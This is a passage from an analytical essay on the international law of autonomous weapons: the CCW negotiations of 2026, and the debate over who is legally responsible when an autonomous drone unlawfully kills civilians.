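The American military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher gave the best-known defence of existing law in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argue that critics confuse an unlawful weapon with an unlawful use of a lawful one. A machine that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may still be lawful to use in a tank battle in an empty desert, or against warships far out at sea. The same machine might be unlawful to use in a city, and existing law is already enough to decide that.

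Schmitt and Thurnher apply the same approach to proportionality. Armed forces already have procedures for estimating how many civilians a strike may harm, and a machine could run similar estimates. People would set cautious limits beforehand on how much expected civilian harm to allow for each kind of target. A commander who could not trust those limits in a particular place could not lawfully send the machine there. A ban might also deprive armies of weapons that would spare civilians.

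In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that states should ban fully autonomous weapons by treaty before they became established. They describe a mother who runs after her children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may recognize her fear and the children's game, whereas a machine may detect two armed people and a third running towards it. The two groups concluded that a fully autonomous weapon could not make such judgements and would lack the compassion that sometimes stops people from killing.

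The desert example is a good answer to the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with IHL, but it offers less reassurance about how an army would use such a weapon once it had one. A commander under attack in a town may use whatever is available, and outsiders may be unable to learn what limits the operators set. A ban would remove that temptation, but it would also forbid uses in the desert or at sea that threaten few civilians. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends largely on whether one trusts armies to keep the machines where they can work lawfully.

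Unlike Schmitt and Thurnher, Liu thinks existing IHL is insufficient, partly because it offers guiding principles where soldiers need definite rules. Liu quotes the legal scholar David Kennedy, who doubted that anything less than a clear rule could work in the chaos of war and warned that vague standards may legitimize force more than they restrain it. In 2012, Liu wanted rules, backed by monitoring and enforcement, that would secure the machines' possible humanitarian benefits and limit their development, but did not call for a ban, unlike Human Rights Watch.

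Liu does not draft these rules in the 2012 article and says little about who would enforce them. Liu expects resistance because states rarely restrict weapons that promise them military superiority. The article's analysis of precautions nevertheless suggests that a useful rule might limit where an autonomous system may operate, for how long and against what. In its September 2026 report, the expert group calls on states to set similar limits on the types of target, duration, geographical area and scale of an operation. The group also asks for ways to stop the machine where feasible, and for safeguards against operators relying too much on its output.

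### The mandate of November 2026

That report binds nobody, and the members of the CCW had to decide what should follow it. They met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), compared the main proposals with the adopted final document:

| Proposal or decision | Document to produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
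|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven-country group | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Conference proposal | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument with its legal nature left open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The seven countries were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating a treaty rather than repeating old discussions. Elmer Schialer of Peru made the conference proposal for a protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding treaty, in *98 States support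 a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The United States made a case similar to Schmitt and Thurnher's. In a paper of 4 November, it argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. It preferred a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

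In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, describes the final night. At about two in the morning, a draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Thöni confirmed to reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate", but did not name them. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the opponents who weakened the agreement.

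The mandate still goes modestly further than a 2023 decision, quoted in CCW (2025), which asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument". They must now draft the instrument itself. They will examine how existing IHL applies, what measures would help states carry it out, and whether states need to codify or develop the law. They must also recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. The group's formal task therefore includes the question on which Liu disagrees with Schmitt and Thurnher, whether existing law is enough.

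The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and restricts the rest. In a paper for the conference, it said the experts' September report had mostly restated general principles because states could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict.

The experts must work by consensus, so any government that opposed a treaty in November can also block a recommendation for one in 2028. On 29 October 2026, however, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. 日本時事新聞 reports that 163 countries voted in favour and nine abstained, including China. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Any protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

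## Who is responsible when such a system breaks the law

Rules on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate limit how people may use it, but they don't establish who is responsible when it kills someone it shouldn't have. Liu fears that nobody will be, and bases the argument on two distinctions that legal philosophers had drawn with human beings in mind.

### Causing harm and answering for it

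H. L. A. Hart pointed out that people use the word "responsible" in several senses. A storm may be responsible for the loss of a ship because it caused the loss, but only the captain can stand trial. The captain had a role with duties, and the mental capacity to understand and control his conduct. Liu thinks an armed machine is like the storm, because it can cause a death without being legally liable for it.

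Peter Cane distinguished prospective responsibility, the duties that bind someone before an act, from historic responsibility, accountability for the act afterwards. Programmers can write the duties into a machine's software, and the machine may then follow them more reliably than a frightened soldier would. But Liu says current law cannot hold the machine accountable if it breaks them. Liu doubts that punishing a machine would serve any purpose, and the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, gives the court jurisdiction only over natural persons.

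Prosecutors will therefore look for a human to hold responsible, and Liu warns that this could make a scapegoat of the person closest to the machine, who may have had little to do with what it did. The machine's own decision "may break the causal chain" between that person and the harm.

This step is weaker than the others. Courts generally treat a causal chain as broken when another person freely intervenes or when something quite abnormal happens. A man who lets an aggressive dog into a playground is still to blame if it bites someone, even though the dog chose whom to bite. Liu declines to treat machines as combatants, so it is hard to see why a machine's decision should have the legal effect of a free human choice. The person would have a better excuse if nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. The legal scholar Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and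 the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, expects causation to depend on what the developer and user could foresee, and warns that some software may be too opaque for anyone to apply this test.

The evidence for the scapegoating itself is better. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which pilots still took the blame even though automated systems had taken over more and more of the flying. She sees the same tendency in some cases involving self-driving vehicles. These cases suggest that the law may hold the wrong person responsible.

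Liu also borrows an argument from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh about networks and swarms. If fifty small drones share what they see and divide the targets among themselves, no single drone controls the attack, so on Coeckelbergh's account only the swarm as a whole acts. The law tries to connect a result to a definite person or body, and Liu thinks it is poorly equipped to do this when the result emerges from many parts. But armies have long spread decisions among many people. An artillery strike may involve a spotter, an analyst, a gun crew and an approving officer, and a court can still ask what each of them knew and did. A swarm is a harder case if the decisive step happened in software that none of the people involved understood.

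Liu concludes that autonomous and remote systems "will inevitably have much lower levels of responsibility" for breaches, but the argument up to that point shows only that they may.

### Hacked drones and hired guards

The conclusion covers remote systems even though Liu finds strictly remote control unproblematic. This is in part because Liu uses "remote" broadly, to include some machines that act partly on their own.

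Liu's other reason is hacking. In 2011 a computer virus infected Creech Air Base in Nevada, a command centre for American drones, and Iran claimed to have brought down a stealth drone by breaking into its systems. Neither incident involved a hacker firing a drone's weapons. The virus seemed harmless, and Liu does not confirm Iran's claim. But if a missile from a compromised drone hit a market, investigators might be unable to tell whether the pilot or an intruder had fired it. The pilot could falsely blame a hacker, or might be unable to prove that a real one was responsible. The victims might not know which country had attacked them.

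This is a problem of proof, because somebody did intend the strike and investigators might identify that person with better records. With an autonomous system, they may establish everything that happened and still find nobody with a guilty mind.

Liu hopes that settling these questions early will avert the allegations of impunity that private military companies had faced. The comparison is fair as a warning about delay, but a contractor can be put on trial, whereas a drone has no mind for a court to judge, however it is classified. In 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. American juries eventually convicted four of the guards, and President Trump pardoned all four in 2020. The obstacles in that case were political will and jurisdiction, and better rules for classifying contractors might have helped with jurisdiction.

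### A strike on a minibus

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to search a stretch of road for two hours and destroy enemy military trucks. The software mistakes a minibus for a truck and the drone kills nine civilians. Whether anyone is guilty of a war crime depends mainly on what the people involved intended and knew.

The operator may be responsible, depending on their state of mind. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, distinguishes three guilty states of mind. An operator who launches the drone in order to kill the passengers has direct intent, one who is virtually certain that it will attack civilians has knowledge, and one who realizes that it could but launches it anyway is reckless. Recklessness is sometimes enough under customary international law, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and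 knowledge. An operator who saw the drone attack a minibus last week and sends it out again might therefore be guilty under customary law but not under the Statute.

If the drone had never made this mistake before and nothing in its tests suggested that it would, the operator has committed no war crime under either body of law. An operator who honestly but very carelessly believed that the drone could recognize a minibus has not committed one either, because gross negligence is not enough. The separate crime of launching an attack that will cause clearly excessive civilian harm does not cover these cases, since the operator must know that the harm will follow. National military law may still punish carelessness, for example as dereliction of duty.

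#### The commander

Liu's article does not discuss command responsibility, the doctrine lawyers would naturally try next. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the one for the operator, so the doctrine looks like a way to close the gap in responsibility.

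Command responsibility closes very little of the gap. As Heller explains, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a crime only if a subordinate committed one. Nearly all scholars agree that a drone is not a subordinate, though Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue otherwise. The commander may be guilty if the operator was, but if the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime to prevent or punish. The doctrine therefore adds a defendant only in cases that already have one, which are not the cases that worry Liu. A commander who personally orders the strike can also be directly liable, but only with the same guilty state of mind required of the operator.

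The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends the responsibility of commanders on other grounds in "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019). He is concerned with moral responsibility, as is much of the debate that Oimann maps in "The Responsibility Gap and LAWS" (2022). Himmelreich argues that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. The commander in the example chose the road, the two hours and the type of target, and could have kept the drone on the ground.

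This is a good reply to Liu's claim about the causal chain, because the commander's decision remains part of that chain even when the machine makes its own. But it doesn't supply the missing mental element, since a commander can control whether a harm occurs without having any idea that it will.

#### The developer

The more autonomous a weapon is, the more of its behavior developers determine before any soldier uses it. The legal scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack therefore asked, in "Mind the Gap" (2014), whether developers could be liable for war crimes. One obstacle they consider is that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and a programmer may have finished the targeting software years before the war began.

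Heller, who is more confident, imagines an autonomous weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about the defect, but the programmer who had tested the weapon did. Heller says that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, so there is no gap in responsibility. Similarly, a developer who knew that the drone could not tell minibuses from trucks, and hid this from the army, might be guilty when the operator was not.

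But aiding and abetting normally means helping someone else commit a crime, and in Heller's example the officer has committed none. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who hides a defect to save a contract has a different purpose. Prosecutors might do better to argue that the programmer committed the crime through the officer, since the Statute allows a person to commit a crime through someone who is not guilty. They would then have to prove that the programmer controlled what the officer did and had the required intent, which is difficult if the programmer only kept quiet.

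Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, examines how far doctrines such as innocent agency, superior responsibility, and liability for risk-taking can stretch. As Heller quotes her, she thinks some errors are inevitable because designers build these systems to make non-deterministic decisions in open environments. No programmer can write rules for every situation a drone will encounter, and the drone may work out its own way of reaching its goal. Innocent agency works well for someone who deliberately sends a drone to kill civilians. Only a risk-based doctrine can cover an error that nobody foresaw, and only if somebody took an unreasonable risk.

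Victims might sue the manufacturer instead, since they would not have to prove a guilty mind in a civil claim. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that civil liability also falls short. In the United States, for example, the government has broad immunity from claims over combat, and manufacturers often have a defence if they built a weapon to the government's specifications.

#### The state

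Liu does not discuss state responsibility either, and this is the more serious omission. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of anything. The families of the nine passengers, or more likely their government, would have to show that the strike broke a rule binding on the state that launched it, without having to show what any individual knew.

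In many versions of the drone example, the state did break the law. If its army never tested the drone on minibuses, or sent it to a road full of evacuees, the army failed to take feasible precautions. The case is harder when everyone was careful, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks the rule of distinction. If it doesn't, the state has committed no wrong that requires reparation.

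A state can compensate victims without a court ruling on whether its attack was lawful, as happened after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. No member of the crew faced prosecution.

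State responsibility therefore undermines Liu's claim if "impunity" means that nobody is held responsible, but it leaves the narrower worry that no person will be punished. Other scholars have also neglected the state's role, which Bérénice Boutin calls relatively underexplored in the context of military AI. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2022) found that nobody disputes that humans must retain responsibility, but that there had been little policy discussion of how this would work in practice.

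### Is the gap any bigger than the one soldiers leave?

Heller accepts that some strikes by autonomous weapons will leave nobody criminally responsible, but denies that this is a reason to prohibit the weapons, because the same is true of some mistakes by human soldiers. A soldier commits no war crime by attacking an ambulance he believes is a tank, or by killing a child after mistaking a stuffed animal for a grenade. A bombardier commits no crime if wind unexpectedly carries bombs meant for a military base into a nearby suburb. Heller says the lack of criminal responsibility would be a reason for prohibition only if autonomous weapons would make such errors more often than soldiers do.

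Liu also argues that involving many people in an autonomous weapon makes a gap in responsibility less likely, contrary to the complaint that it leaves no one responsible. One guilty person is enough to avoid a gap, and the more people are involved, the more likely it is that at least one of them knew of the danger. The weapon's logs may also preserve a record of orders, which a rifle would not. People who keep using a weapon after it has gone wrong can hardly plead ignorance.

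This is a powerful reply to Liu. The claim that machines will have "much lower levels of responsibility" compares them with soldiers, but Liu never examines how often soldiers escape responsibility. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. If that is roughly right, most of the civilians killed in those wars died from a type of error that usually leads to no criminal conviction.

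In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* followed Heller's article, which it had published, with a symposium. Liu did not take part. Bo agreed there that a gap already exists but did not accept that it was inevitable. She argued that armies often call something a "mistake" when the real cause is how they choose targets. She also questioned whether anyone can separate human errors from machine errors well enough to count them. Her example was Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. According to a source in a report by *+972 Magazine*, staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to check that the target was male. If the target turns out to be a civilian, the error comes partly from the software and partly from the people who approved its choice.

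In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) defended his view that a state may use an autonomous weapon only in situations where the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state must prove this. He accepted that people may trust software too much, but said that only evidence can show whether working with it makes their decisions better or worse. He did not return to accountability, so Bo's criticisms on that subject remain unanswered.

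Heller's comparison is the right place to start, but whether an error can repeat matters as well as the number of unaccountable errors. A soldier who mistakes a minibus for a truck makes that mistake once, while a software defect may affect every drone that runs the software. The first strike is therefore more dangerous, since others may follow within minutes. It is also easier to punish someone for the second strike if somebody had time to learn of the defect and stop the fleet.

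Bo expects the law to focus less on people who intended to attack civilians and more on people who failed to supervise a system or ignored a known risk. As of her reply, though, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. Such a change would cover the operator who relaunched the faulty drone. But if courts lower the standard far enough to convict someone for every bad strike, they will punish people who did nothing seriously wrong, which is the scapegoating Liu fears.

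### Liu's return to the question in 2016

Liu co-edited the 2016 book in which Jain's chapter appeared and wrote the next chapter, "Refining responsibility", which distinguishes two types of responsibility issue that autonomous weapons raise. The 2012 article needed a distinction like this. In a footnote, Liu uses Hart's terms to warn of a gap between role and outcome, since people can do everything their roles require and the result can still be unlawful harm. But the main text uses "impunity" both for that situation and for cases in which someone fails in a duty and escapes punishment.

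The remedy depends on whether anyone failed in a duty. If someone did, for example by hiding a test result or launching a drone with a known defect, states can extend criminal liability to recklessness, require better records and investigate properly. If everyone did what their role required, these measures don't help. States can then treat the deaths as an accident, agree to compensate the victims without proof of fault, or decline to use the weapon where such accidents are likely. The 2012 article's proposal to allocate responsibility in advance suits cases in which someone is at fault. In other cases, it would settle who compensates the victims, but it could not make anyone deserve punishment.
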